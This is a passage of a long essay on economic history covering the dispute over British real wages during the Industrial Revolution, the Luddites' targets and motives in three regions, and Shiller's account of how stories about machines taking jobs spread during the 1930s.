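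When Allen simulated the economy with this model, wages stalled and then recovered at about the right dates. He had fitted the model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, so the timing in between is a fair test. The stall disappeared when he removed population growth. But population grew as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so he concludes that population growth alone cannot explain the stall.

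Ricardo also expected recovery through savings, but in Allen's model machines do not take over tasks from people. Allen's wage series supports the claim that workers can wait decades for a share in growth, but it does not by itself show that machines displaced them.

### The dispute over wages

Most economic historians agree about the money wages in this record but disagree about prices. In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), Feinstein found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s, after allowing for unemployment, dependants and the costs of town life. Gregory Clark, who is more optimistic, calculated that real wages rose by 51 per cent between 1815 and 1851, compared with 21 per cent in Feinstein's series and 25 per cent in Allen's. All three series are flat before 1815.

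Much of the difference comes from the price of bread. Clark inferred it from the price of wheat, because he suspected bakers had let the quality of the loaf decline. Allen replied in *Pessimism preserved* (2007) with a new index that combined the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's. He used the prices people paid for bread, and argued that the law fixed the quality of a standard loaf. He thought better milling and more competition explained why bread had become cheaper relative to wheat. He accepted Clark's figures for rent, but his index was much closer to Feinstein's.

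Allen also objected that Clark, relying partly on a political pamphlet from 1734, gave bread too small a share of the family budget. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, Clark later raised the weight of bread but kept his bread prices. They prefer Allen's index, and they show that real wages rose by anywhere from 8 to 40 per cent between 1770 and 1833, depending on the published wage and price series. Even the highest estimate is only about half a per cent a year.

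Clark also thinks output grew more slowly than Allen's sources suggest. He estimates that output per person grew by 29 per cent between 1760 and 1860, against Crafts's 73 per cent, and on his figures workers gained more than the owners of capital. Allen replied that Clark had relied on rents from new lettings, which exceed average rents when prices are rising, and had therefore overestimated national income in 1801 and underestimated growth after it. Allen added that the pause still appears with Clark's wage figures, though it is milder.

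Nicholas Crafts's *Slow real wage growth during the industrial revolution* is a more serious challenge because it accepts that real wages grew slowly. Crafts distinguishes what wages could buy from what they cost employers, measured in the goods workers produced. If cloth becomes cheaper and bread more expensive, a mill worker on the same money wage costs his employer more yards of cloth but can buy fewer loaves. Crafts finds that wages measured against the economy's products grew about as fast as labour productivity, so labour's share of national income changed little. He concludes that economists who want an example of labour-saving technology seriously reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere".

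ITIF (2020) summarises Crafts's figures as a 12 per cent rise in real wages and a 16 per cent rise in output per worker between 1770 and 1820. Allen's figures of 12 and 46 per cent cover different dates. Over Crafts's fifty years, Allen's growth rates imply rises of about 12 per cent in wages and 23 per cent in output per worker, so the two agree about wages and differ moderately about output. Much of Allen's gap between output and wages opened after 1820.

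If Crafts is right, workers gained little mainly because there was little to share and food was expensive. That weakens the claim that capitalists took the gains from machinery, but a stable share of national income would not have made food easier for workers to afford.

Other studies suggest that incomes were higher or that slow wage growth had a different cause. *Unreal wages* uses payments to workers hired by the year, and suggests that estimates based on day wages understate incomes in the Industrial Revolution. These workers may have earned more partly by working more days, rather than through higher daily pay. *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) accepts the pause in wage growth but attributes it to rapid population growth. It puts productivity growth at 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860, too slow to offset much pressure on wages. Crafts's review,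 *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), suggests that slow wage growth may even count as a good outcome given such rapid population growth.

The pause in average real wage growth between about 1800 and 1830 therefore seems well established. Its cause is much less certain, because technology, population and food prices were all changing at once.

### What ended the pause

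Acemoglu and Johnson use the task model to explain the record. Cheap machine-spun yarn had created the weaving jobs that took in displaced spinners. When the power loom displaced weavers, spinning was already mechanized and no other industry was booming. Coal hewers in Northumberland, for example, earned 2.75 shillings a day around 1801 and 2.70 in 1822. Cheaper cloth also freed little money for other purchases, because clothing makes up 8 per cent of the family budget in Allen's price index. Halving its price would have freed only 4 per cent.

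Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that wages recovered when new technology began to create tasks for people. Railways did so from the 1830s, and after about 1850 factories needed many more people for design, repair and clerical work. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they add that workers gain from higher productivity only if they can bargain for a share of it. In the early nineteenth century, workers could neither vote nor legally combine to raise wages. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages recovered partly because trade unions grew stronger and more men gained the vote.

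The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey uses the same record in *The Technology Trap* (2019). He divides technologies into those that replace workers and those that help them do more. Early textile machines replaced skilled adults, and children could tend many of the machines. Later machinery needed more skilled operators, and wages rose. Frey also emphasises political power, but mainly to explain why mechanisation went ahead. Earlier rulers had often blocked labour-replacing machines for fear of unrest, but British governments during the Industrial Revolution sided with the manufacturers. In explaining the recovery, Frey gives more weight to the kind of machine than Acemoglu and Johnson do, and less to institutions.

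The dates fit some of these explanations better than others. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that real wages were growing steadily from the mid or late 1830s. Fewer than one in ten men could vote before 1832, and most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867. Workers' votes therefore cannot have started this growth, though they may have strengthened it later. Railway building began at about the right time, but it also fits Allen's explanation, because railways added a lot of capital as well as creating new jobs. His model treats all capital alike, so it cannot separate these two effects.

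They also disagree about whether workers had to wait for higher wages. Allen thinks wages could not have kept pace with output, because income had to move towards property owners before they would save enough to equip the economy. Acemoglu and Johnson think people could have chosen different machinery and organised factories differently. Allen's conclusion depends on his assumption that only landlords and capitalists saved. If the government had raised the money for houses and drains through taxes or loans, for example, profits might not have needed to rise as much.

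## The view that the Luddites fought over pay and control, not machines

Some historians doubt that the Luddites broke machines because they feared losing work to them, though optimists and pessimists about machinery usually both assume it. Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952) argued that eighteenth-century workers often wrecked an employer's property simply to win a dispute with him, and called the practice "collective bargaining by riot". E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), wanted to rescue the Luddite croppers, among others, from "the enormous condescension of posterity". Binfield, who collected the Luddites' letters, reads many of them as arguments about custom and rights. The journalist Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023), written for general readers, similarly argues that the Luddites objected to how factory owners used machines, not to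 technology itself.

The Luddites' choice of targets is one test of this view. Workers who wanted better pay would have attacked employers who paid badly, whatever machines they used, while workers who feared replacement would have attacked labour-saving machines, whatever the owner paid. Targets differed between the framework knitters, the croppers and the cotton weavers.

### Bargaining by riot

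Many of Hobsbawm's cases come from long before Ned Ludd. In 1738 weavers at Melksham in Wiltshire cut the warps in the looms of a clothier who had lowered his rates. Northumberland miners burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise. In 1802 Wiltshire shearmen, who did the same work as Yorkshire's croppers, attacked the mills of unpopular clothiers and also burned their hayricks, barns and kennels, which posed no threat to the shearmen's work.

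For most of these workers, a strike would have been less effective than breaking frames. They lived scattered over many villages, had no strike funds and could not easily stop hungry neighbours from taking their work, but nobody could work on a smashed frame. In an 1814 letter, the town clerk of Nottingham explained that knitters were able to strike against one hosiery firm because most of its knitters owned their frames and could refuse its orders. Other firms controlled their knitters by renting frames to them, and the clerk thought that breaking the frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce those firms.

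Hobsbawm accepted that workers sometimes attacked new machines because they threatened their living, and he counted the shearmen among these workers. But he thought such attacks were rarer and more selective than people supposed. The Lancashire rioters of 1778 to 1780 spared spinning jennies with up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which only a factory could use. He thought workers cared about keeping their jobs and their customary standard of life, including their freedom and dignity, and resisted a machine only if it threatened these. Within Luddism, he applied the idea of bargaining only to the knitters of Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire.

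### Nottinghamshire: old frames and cheap stockings

The stocking frame was the oldest machine the Luddites attacked. William Lee invented it near Nottingham in 1589, so knitters had used it for more than two centuries. Most knitters in the villages around Nottingham rented their frames and earned piece rates from hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work and sold the stockings. The knitters owed rent every week, even when they had no work.

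Randall (2006), in *'Engines of Mischief'*, traces the trouble of 1811 to several changes in the trade. Piece rates were falling because hosiery and lace were selling badly. During the boom a few years earlier, people with no connection to knitting had bought frames as an investment and rented them out, which drew in more knitters than the trade could now support. Employers were also taking on more women and apprentices, and some hosiers had begun to sell "cut-ups". A proper stocking came off the frame already shaped, or "full-fashioned". For a cut-up, the knitter made a broad flat cloth on a wide frame, and someone then cut stocking shapes out of it and sewed them up. Cut-ups were cheap and of poor quality, and knitting the cloth took much less skill.

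Knitters had long used wide frames to make pantaloons and other goods without dispute, but they objected to using them for stockings. The *Nottingham Review* likewise reported in December 1811 that the Luddites were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods made on them were worthless and gave the trade a bad name.

The first protests were mild. Early in 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold entered workshops and removed the jack-wires from frames that were making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without ruining them. The hosiers would not give way. On 11 March a crowd marched into Nottingham to complain of hardship, and later that day another crowd broke fifty frames at Arnold. More attacks followed, and on 26 March a public meeting of hosiers condemned the violence but recommended that the trade pay the "old prices" for all full-fashioned work. This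 agreement seems to have held through the summer.

In the autumn trade got worse, more hosiers turned to wide frames, and the attacks resumed. Threatening letters were now signed "Ned Ludd". Randall retells the story that Ludd was an apprentice who knitted too loosely. When he was told to "square his needles", which meant adjusting the mechanism, he flattened it with a hammer. Randall thinks the knitters chose this unheroic namesake with some irony. On the night of 10 November a party attacked the house of a hosier at Bulwell, probably one Edward Hollingworth. The defenders killed one attacker, but the others forced their way in and smashed all the wide frames. They broke up the furniture in revenge but left the standard frames alone.

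By the end of the month the Luddites were also smashing ordinary frames whose owners paid reduced prices, and in some cases frames worked by women. These targets fit Hobsbawm's view, since whether a hosier kept a frame, a type of machine two centuries old, could depend on what he paid. They also show that the knitters wanted to control who did the work, at the expense of women and of men who had not served an apprenticeship.

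The letters fit this view. In March 1812 someone writing from "head Quarters" warned the hosier George Rowbottom that no knitter in four named places would take work unless it was "full price full fashion and proper price and size". In the song "General Ludd's Triumph", the general's anger "is entirely confined to wide frames / And to those that old prices abate". A declaration from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest", dated 1 January 1812, cited a charter from Charles II that the knitters believed let them destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. Knitters also wrote openly to the hosiers, asking for advice on a petition to Parliament and promising "a reciprocal Advantage in the Trade".

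Hobsbawm goes a little too far, though, when he writes that the East Midland movement was not directed against new machinery at all. The wide frame was not new, but making stockings on it was, and this saved skilled labour. The Duke of Newcastle, lord lieutenant of the county, told the Home Office in November 1811 that the method let manufacturers employ women where they had previously employed men. The knitters had reason to fear for their jobs as well as their rates. But they asked for a price list, proper stockings and limits on entry to the trade, none of which required them to stop using frames.

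### Parliament and the framework knitters

Hansard reports that on 14 February 1812 the Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, told the Commons that the rioters had broken nearly 1,000 frames. He said the government had sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham between 14 November and 9 December, more than it had ever needed for a local disturbance. Two more regiments followed in January. Ryder traced the trouble to a boom after 1808, when South America opened to British trade and investors put new frames to work, and to the collapse of that market about two years later. He said the riots had no connection with anything "beyond the disputes of the masters and journeymen".

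Ryder nevertheless asked for the death penalty. Courts could already transport frame breakers for up to fourteen years under an Act of 1788, but hardly anyone would give evidence. Many of the broken frames were in knitters' own homes, and Ryder believed that these knitters were helping the breakers. The Frame Breaking Act, which became law on 20 March 1812, made it a capital crime to destroy a stocking or lace frame, or to break into a building intending to destroy one. Anyone who had a rented frame in the house and knew of its destruction had to tell the owner within 24 hours and a magistrate within 48. The Act was due to expire in March 1814. It covered only hosiery and lace, so it gave no special protection to the cloth-finishing machines of Yorkshire.

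Lord Byron, whose family home was in Nottinghamshire, gave his first speech in the House of Lords against the bill on 27 February 1812. Two days earlier he had written to Lord Holland, in a letter quoted by King's Collections, that Holland might think him "half a frame-breaker myself". In Hansard's report of the debate, Byron blamed poverty and eighteen years of war for the frame-breaking, and asked whether there was not "blood enough upon your penal code". He also said that with one kind of frame "one man performed the work of many", which left the others to starve. His account was therefore close to the popular modern one, in which machines cost men their jobs.

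His opponents disagreed with him about machinery as well as punishment. The Lord Chancellor said that the improvements had all been to the workers' advantage. Lord Lauderdale, who also disliked the government's trade policy, said that every improvement in machinery soon created more demand for labour than before. This was the optimists' case, but it did not address the complaint of knitters whose hosier had cut what he paid them for each pair of stockings.

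That spring, the framework knitter Gravener Henson led a committee that collected more than 10,000 signatures within days for a parliamentary bill against fraud and abuses in the trade. The select committee that examined the bill accepted in its second report, reprinted on the website Luddite Bicentenary (2012), that workmen suffered "deductions in various ways" from their pay. But it concluded that legislation alone could not prevent these deductions and that trade should "find its own level". It advised dropping several of the hosiery clauses and keeping some rules for lace.

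On 24 July the Lords rejected what remained of the bill. In the debate, also on the Luddite Bicentenary site, Lauderdale said that employers facing a minimum wage would dismiss men when trade was slack rather than pay it. He thought it monstrous to ban a cheap stocking that people wanted to buy. The Prime Minister, Lord Liverpool, recommended *laisser faire* and credited machinery with Britain's lead in manufactures. The peers hardly discussed whether frames were replacing knitters, because the bill was about wages and the quality of goods.

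### Yorkshire: the croppers and the shearing frame

Croppers finished woollen cloth by raising its nap with the prickly heads of teasels and then cutting the nap level with heavy hand shears. A good cropper could greatly increase the value of a piece of cloth and a bad one could ruin it, which made croppers some of the best-organised workers in the country. The gig mill raised the nap with teasels set on a turning cylinder, and the shearing frame moved shears across the cloth mechanically. Together the two machines could do nearly all of a cropper's skilled work.

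The croppers had already campaigned for years to keep old statutes that restricted the machines. Parliament held inquiries in 1803 and 1806, then repealed the statutes in 1809. William Horsfall had put shearing frames into his mill near Huddersfield in 1807, and others followed after the repeal. When trade collapsed, small master dressers who still finished cloth by hand could not compete, and some of them reluctantly bought frames too.

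The attacks began on 22 February 1812, when about a hundred men with blackened faces smashed the shearing frames in a workshop at Marsh, near Huddersfield, and then did the same at Crosland Moor. Their leader called the roll by number so that nobody would hear a name. In late March about forty men seized the watchman at a mill in Rawdon, near Leeds, and destroyed its shearing frames, all within twenty minutes. At Honley the Luddites smashed a new frame that the owner, James Brook, had already taken apart because he was afraid of them. They left his other shears undamaged, but at one Huddersfield workshop they broke thirty pairs.

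A cropper could still have earned his living with Brook's hand shears but not with the frame, and no letter about prices would have saved the frame. In March 1812 a Luddite wrote to a Mr Smith near Holmfirth, telling him to pull down "those detestable Shearing Frames" within about a week or 300 men would come to destroy them and burn his buildings. He did not ask Smith to raise wages. The letter, which Binfield prints in full, also contains a demand that Parliament "put down all Machinery hurtful to Commonality".

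By early April most of the small dressers had dismantled their frames or lost them, but the large mills were still running. On 9 April a crowd of about 300 attacked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury and caused an estimated £700 of damage. Three nights later a large party attacked Rawfolds mill, whose owner, William Cartwright, had fortified the windows with flagstones and had soldiers sleeping inside. The attackers hammered at the doors under heavy fire and withdrew, leaving behind two badly wounded men, John Booth and Samuel Hartley, who both died. On 18 April someone shot at Cartwright and missed. Horsfall had reportedly said that he would ride up to his saddle girths in Luddite blood. Nine days after the attempt on Cartwright, four men shot Horsfall on the road from Huddersfield market, and he died of his wounds.

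After this the Yorkshire Luddites mostly raided houses for weapons. A secret committee of the Commons found, in a report of 8 July printed in Hansard, that they had taken all the arms around Huddersfield. It also published an oath that included a promise to kill any traitor. The committee admitted that it did not know what the men ultimately wanted.

In January 1813 a special commission of judges tried the Yorkshire prisoners at York. A man who had been with Horsfall's killers gave evidence against them, and the authorities hanged George Mellor and two others for the murder. Eight days later they hanged fourteen more men, some for the attack on Rawfolds and others for robbing houses of arms and money. Randall writes that historians generally agree these executions ended the movement as a serious threat.

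Thompson, whom Randall quotes, sees Luddism as more than a fight over machines. He places it at the point when the state abandoned its old protective laws and imposed free-market economics against the conscience of working people. Hobsbawm makes a related argument about the west of England, where around 1800 the weavers were organising against an influx of extra workers and the shearmen against machines. He writes that both groups were trying to control the labour market.

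But the croppers wanted control over whether anyone used the machine at all. A price list would not have helped them, because an employer with a shearing frame had little use for their skill at any price. "Pay and control" fairly describes the knitters' dispute but only half of the croppers'. Binfield sees a similar difference in the letters, where the Nottinghamshire writers often looked for common ground with "gentlemen" hosiers, while the Yorkshire writers mostly threatened. Randall thinks the croppers had stopped arguing because nobody in authority was listening.

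### Lancashire and Cheshire: the power loom

The cotton weavers of the north-west feared the power loom. Edmund Cartwright had invented one around 1787, but manufacturers could not use it profitably until about 1811, and then only for coarse calico. They were just beginning to build weaving factories, so the new looms cannot yet have caused much of the fall in weavers' rates. The weavers were acting on what they expected the looms to do, and they were right about hand weaving as a trade. One informer reported that the weavers disagreed about politics but were "determined to do away with those steam looms".

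In April 1812 Thomas Garside, a Stockport manufacturer, received a letter signed "General Justice". The writer gave him seven days to remove his dressing machines, which strengthened the warp so that it could withstand a power loom. The Luddites had considered burning the factory, the writer said, but did not want to hurt the "Industrious Masters" who rented other parts of it. They meant to destroy dressing machines and steam looms, "Let Who Will be the Owners". Unlike in Nottingham, an employer could not escape by paying more.

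The events were much more confused than the letter. On 14 April a crowd broke the windows of several Stockport weaving factories, then more than 3,000 people returned to one of them, Goodair's, and destroyed the looms and the cloth on them. In the following days two men in women's clothes, who called themselves "General Ludd's wives", led parties around the district demanding food and money. Manchester had five days of food riots. On 20 April a crowd attacked Daniel Burton's power-loom factory at Middleton, and the defenders shot and fatally wounded five people. The attackers came back the next day with armed miners, failed again to get into the mill, and burned Burton's house. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms, causing a loss of more than £6,000.

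Many of these people did not work at looms. Those killed at Middleton included two cotton workers, two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. Binfield thinks the north-western letters mix different voices because the industrial population was new and lacked the shared customs of an old trade. Randall rejects this, because the cotton weavers had run a large petition campaign and a strike in 1808 and were as well organised as any weavers in the country.

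Historians also disagree about how political Luddism became. Thompson called it "a quasi-insurrectionary movement", while Malcolm Thomis argued in *The Luddites* (1970) that the Luddites broke machines as a deliberate policy and had little to do with radicals. John Dinwiddy later concluded that trade and politics became linked in Lancashire, Cheshire and Yorkshire, but found no sign of this in the East Midlands. The difference fits the histories of the trades, since the knitters still had a bill before Parliament in the summer of 1812, while the other trades had already lost their cases there.

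### War, blocked trade and the price of bread

Many people at the time thought the main causes of the unrest were war, lost trade and expensive food, not machines or employers. From 1807 British governments used a set of decrees, the Orders in Council, to blockade ports under French control. The orders offended the United States, an important market for Lancashire cotton and Yorkshire woollens, which closed its ports to British ships in 1809. In April 1812 Yorkshire merchants reported more than £1,000,000 worth of unsold cloth. The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor, and food prices rose. In the Commons debate of 18 February, according to Hansard, Sir Thomas Turton said that the rioters were "in want of bread" and that the war was the root of every smaller evil.

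Four days earlier, when Ryder introduced his bill, John Smith, one of Nottingham's own MPs, had named the decay of trade as the primary cause. He also criticised some employers for paying their workers in drapery, shoes or food at inflated prices, so that a man owed twenty shillings a week might receive goods worth about fifteen. He said he had never seen so much misery in the town.

The slump explains the timing of Luddism better than machinery does. Horsfall's shearing frames ran for almost five years before Luddites first attacked a Yorkshire mill, and knitters had used wide frames for even longer. Hobsbawm noted that employers tended to introduce machines in good years, when workers could find other jobs and minded less. By the time trade turned down, the machines were in place and employers had trained new people to run them.

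Hunger explains the targets less well. Hungry people in Manchester seized food, as English crowds had done for generations, but the men at Honley chose a more specific target, breaking one shearing frame and sparing the other shears. The slump also made the machines more of a threat, because it forced small dressers to buy them to cut costs. A recovery in trade cannot have ended the attacks, because machine breaking in all three regions had largely stopped by the end of April 1812, and the government did not withdraw the Orders in Council until June.

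Soldiers are a much more likely reason. Randall gives about 7,000 troops in and around Manchester, 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire. Hobsbawm gives a total of 12,000, which he notes was far more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. One estimate that includes the local militia reaches 35,000. General Maitland, who commanded in the north, also relied on night patrols, spies and mass arrests.

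### Whether it worked

In Nottinghamshire, frame-breaking did raise pay for a time. Besides the "old prices" of March 1811, the hosiers agreed in November to come closer to the rates the workers wanted, and some silk firms added sixpence a pair for black silk hose. The knitters publicly thanked the firms that had signed, and Randall takes the published list as a sign that those firms' frames were now safe. But the hosiers who signed could not bind the rest, and those who kept underpaying could undersell them. By January the attacks were as frequent as ever. The knitters failed to get the legal price list that would have solved this problem.

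Attacks continued on and off in the Midlands after 1812. In June 1816 a group destroyed more than fifty lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough. The last executions for that raid took place in April 1817.

Hobsbawm thinks machine breaking was about as effective as any other form of union pressure available at the time, judging it by whether workers held their rates steady. On that measure, several eighteenth-century riots succeeded. He also thinks it could delay machines locally, although it could not stop industrial capitalism. After the Wiltshire attacks of 1802, the clothiers of Trowbridge put off using gig mills and shearing frames. A petition of 1816 complained that the town had had none of these machines during the war and that they were now "Increasing Every Day". The delay lasted up to fourteen years, a large part of a shearman's working life.

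The results in 1812 depended on the size of the employer. Small master dressers in Yorkshire did not try to reinstall their shearing frames, at least in the months after the attacks. The fortified mills kept using theirs, and their cheaply finished cloth made it harder for the small shops to do without frames. In the north-west one weaving factory had burned down, and Burton announced that he would not run his looms again, but the weavers won no concession on power looms. In both trades, the attacks delayed the machines only briefly.

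It is hard to say how much of any delay in adopting machines workers caused, because many employers disliked the machines too. In Rossendale, merchants and woollen manufacturers passed resolutions against power looms some years before workers smashed the looms. Hobsbawm concedes that he cannot separate the effect of the workers' threats from that of the employers' own reluctance, though he credits the workers with taking the initiative.

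### How "Luddite" became an insult

In 1812 "Luddite" meant a follower of Ned Ludd, and newspapers had to explain the word to their readers. The Yorkshire men also called themselves "redressers" and, according to one report, "snappers". Randall wonders whether they would be as well remembered as "snappers".

"Luddite" only later took on its modern meaning of a person blindly hostile to new technology. Randall attributes the change to the Victorians' pride in their industry. Hobsbawm blames writers such as Edward Baines and Samuel Smiles, who exaggerated the riots and so made the early manufacturers look heroic for facing them. He quotes a history published in 1950 that still called Luddism a "pointless, frenzied" uprising. In 1959 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites" in his lecture *The Two Cultures*. Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in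 England and France* notes that people who oppose mechanisation are still called Luddites.

Some writers have also defended the word "Luddite". In 1990 the American psychologist Chellis Glendinning published notes towards a "Neo-Luddite" manifesto, whose supporters would judge technologies by their effects on people and communities. Merchant uses "Luddite" in a sense closer to the original, for workers who want a say in how their employers use machines. Neither use quite fits the cropper at Honley, who wanted to get rid of the shearing frame but had no objection to hand shears.

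## The view that stories about machines change the economy

Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale University, thinks popular stories can cause recessions or make them worse. In *Narrative Economics*, an address to the American Economic Association, Shiller (2017) defined a narrative as a simple story or explanation that people like to repeat because it stirs emotion or serves their interests. His book of the same title (Shiller 2020) has two chapters on stories about machines taking jobs.

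He describes a recession as a time when many people decide to put off buying furniture, starting a business or hiring. A frightening story, true or not, can lead many people to do this at once. It may also change how they vote, and so what governments do.

Al Smith, the Democrat who lost the 1928 presidential election, explained in the *Boston Globe* in 1931 how fear of machines could lead to job losses. He wrote that a man who is not sure of his job will hoard his money instead of spending it.

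Suppose a town has 1,000 workers who each earn 20 shillings a week and spend all of it locally. A machine replaces ten of them. The other 990 hear about it, and each starts saving a shilling a week in case they are next. Local businesses lose 990 shillings a week in sales, which is the pay of nearly 50 workers. If employers dismiss that many, the fear will have eliminated about five times as many jobs as the machine did, and the dismissals will seem to confirm the story that machines cause unemployment.

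McCulloch would have answered that somebody would borrow the savings and spend them, but this was not happening in the Depression. In *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress*, Dankert (1933) noted that banks had plenty of money to lend but businessmen, unsure of the future, were not borrowing it. Dankert, who taught economics at Dartmouth College, otherwise shared much of McCulloch's optimism.

### A story as an epidemic

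Shiller describes the spread of a story with a model of infectious disease that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. The model divides a population into S people who have not yet caught the story, I people who are repeating it, and R people who have lost interest. The numbers change over time as follows:

dS/dt = −cSI

dI/dt = cSI − rI

dR/dt = rI

The product S × I is the number of pairs in which one person could pass the story to the other. The contagion rate c is the fraction of those pairs in which the story catches on each period. The forgetting rate r is the fraction of tellers who stop telling it each period. The second equation can be written as dI/dt = I × (cS − r), so the number of tellers grows when cS is greater than r.

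Shiller's example has 100 people, one of whom is already repeating the story, with c = 0.005 and r = 0.05. At the start, cS is 0.495, almost ten times r. The table shows the example calculated in one-week steps.

| Week | Not yet caught the story (S) | Repeating it (I) | Lost interest (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 66 | 30 | 4 |
| 15 | 17 | 67 | 16 |
| 20 | 2 | 65 | 33 |
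| 40 | 0 | 24 | 76 |
| 60 | 0 | 9 | 91 |

The number of tellers peaks at about 70 in week 17, when fewer than ten people have yet to hear the story. The story then fades because its tellers run out of new listeners, even though nobody has refuted it.

A small change in how catchy a story is can greatly change how far it spreads. With r at 0.05, this one would fade from the start if c were below about 0.0005, but would reach more than half the people if c were above about 0.0007. Shiller thinks this is why an old worry can suddenly take off after someone finds a better way to tell it. It also makes an epidemic's origins hard to trace, because they are well in the past by the time the public notices it.

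He accepts that ideas differ from germs in some ways. People may stop repeating a story but keep acting on it, so a worker might still be saving in case of dismissal long after the talk has died down.

### Counting phrases

Nobody recorded most of the conversations that spread such stories, so Shiller counts phrases in print, using Google's database of digitised books and ProQuest, a newspaper archive. The use of "technological unemployment" in books began to rise in 1928 and peaked in 1933, the worst year of the Depression. He compares the curve to that of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in one Liberian county. He says the phrase first appeared in 1917 but doesn't name a writer, whereas Küsters and Schneider found no use of it before Slichter's 1928 article.

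*The Media is the Measure* (Alexopoulos and Cohen, 2009) found a similar pattern in the *New York Times*, where the phrase appeared in 13 articles in the 1920s, 355 in the 1930s and 63 in the 1940s. Related terms such as "displaced workers" followed the same course, so the rise was not just a fashion for one expression.

Shiller also finds waves of alarm about "labour-saving" machines in the depressions of the 1870s and 1890s. In 1894 the *Los Angeles Times* partly blamed machinery for the slump. It reported that hat makers could now produce nearly nine times as much as before, and pointed out that people could not wear nine times as many hats.

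These counts are a rough guide to what people believed. Dankert used the phrase repeatedly in 1933 while arguing that machines would cause no permanent shortage of jobs, and a search would count his article along with the alarmists'. A falling count could mean that people had forgotten the idea or that they took it for granted. Shiller thinks that by the mid-1930s the idea was so familiar that writers no longer needed to name it, and he cites a 1936 *New York Times* article that blamed "newly invented machines" for long-term unemployment without using the phrase.

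### The American debate

The alarm began during a boom. *Labor Response to Machines*, published in The New Republic in 1927, complained that the country had no reliable unemployment figures and so did not know what happened to "the victims of the machine". In March 1928 Senator Robert Wagner asked the Department of Labor for a count. It reported 1.87 million people out of work, or 7.4 per cent, a surprisingly high figure for a prosperous year. In April the *Baltimore Sun* took up Slichter's theory, and Shiller thinks this coverage and the official figure together started the epidemic.

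Stuart Chase, a popular writer on economics, published *Men and Machines* in May 1929. He reasoned that when one man with a machine replaced ten, a few of the ten would find work building and servicing machines, but others would never get their jobs back. If buyers could not keep up with the extra output, he argued, each improvement in production would leave people worse off. He called this "the economy of the mad house" and warned that accelerating unemployment might arrive at any moment. His argument held only if purchasing power had reached its limit, which the optimists denied.

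After the stock market crash in October 1929, many people blamed machines for the Depression. In 1930 a business publication quoted in Kiplinger's *Stories That Move the Economy* listed machines that do the work of many men among the causes of the Depression. The *Los Angeles Times* wrote in 1931 that employers lose a consumer whenever they replace a man with a machine. In 1933 Albert Einstein said that better machinery and organisation had reduced the need for labour, and that the workers who dropped out of the economy could no longer buy what it produced (quoted in Shiller's 2019 lecture slides, *Narrative Economics*).

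The Technocrats, a group at Columbia University led by an engineer called Howard Scott, went further. They thought technicians would have to run the economy. Their book *The A B C of Technocracy* (1933) credited American industry with a billion horsepower of machinery and counted each horsepower as the labour of ten men, so that the machines were already doing the work of ten billion men. But most of these machines must have been running in 1928 too, when more than nine workers in ten had jobs. Scott, who for a few months was as famous as a film star, nevertheless predicted 20 million unemployed within two years unless the country adopted his ideas.

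Union leaders and some employers wanted to share out the available work. William Green, president of the American Federation of Labor, called for shorter hours because he believed the country could no longer employ everyone for eight hours a day, six days a week. Walter Teagle, president of the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey, led a campaign for workers to share jobs. He claimed that if the twelve-hour day of the 1880s had survived until 1928, 40 per cent of workmen would have had no work. Dankert asked whether a twenty-hour day would have left 99.8 per cent of them idle. Dankert supported sharing work as an emergency measure, but thought both men had committed the lump-of-labour fallacy.

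The federal government took the idea seriously for most of the decade. Alexopoulos and Cohen report that President Franklin Roosevelt told a press conference in 1935 that a return to 1929 output would give jobs to only about 80 per cent of the unemployed. That year Harry Hopkins, who ran the government's main work-relief agency, set up a research project on how new industrial methods affected employment. In his 1940 State of the Union address, Roosevelt still said that the country had not found a way to employ the surplus labour that efficient industry had created.

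Manufacturers and prominent scientists responded with a publicity campaign defending machines through advertisements, speeches and exhibits at world fairs. "The machine has been libeled", a chapter in Bix's (2000) *Inventing ourselves out of jobs?*, a standard history of the debate, covers this campaign.

The dial telephone has a small part in Shiller's account. He writes that the prospect of operators losing their jobs troubled people who used the new telephones and added to the fear of the Depression years. In an interview with getAbstract, he chose the dial telephone as his example of that fear. His main evidence is the Senate's vote in 1930 to remove its dial telephones. But in the passage he quotes, Carter Glass, the senator who proposed the removal, objects to callers having to do the telephone company's work for nothing. Shiller gives no evidence that anyone spent less because of the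 dial.

### Economists who disagreed

Most economists rejected the idea of a permanent shortage of jobs, although their reasons changed. Gregory Woirol's history of the debate, which EconoSpeak (2014) quotes, describes a consensus between 1927 and 1929 around purchasing power, the optimists' older argument that buyers who save money on one product will spend it on others. From 1933 to 1940 the consensus rested on flexible prices, the argument that if wages and prices can fall far enough, employers will find it worth hiring the people machines have displaced.

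Meredith Givens, another participant in the debate, estimated that mechanisation explained at most 10 to 15 per cent of joblessness and attributed the rest to "idle machines rather than the busy machines", according to an extract from Bix's book on Econlib. The estimate was meant to reassure, but if 12 million people were unemployed, it still implied that machines had put up to 1.8 million of them out of work.

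Dankert compared the process to a race in which the displacement of workers always stays ahead of their re-employment, by a distance that varies. He thought the gap was probably large in 1933, though nobody could say how large. He believed the Depression would have happened even with few or no new inventions, but that the rapid mechanisation of the 1920s had made it worse. He expected most displaced workers to find jobs eventually, except some older ones whom employers would reject because of their age. He called for unemployment insurance and retraining.

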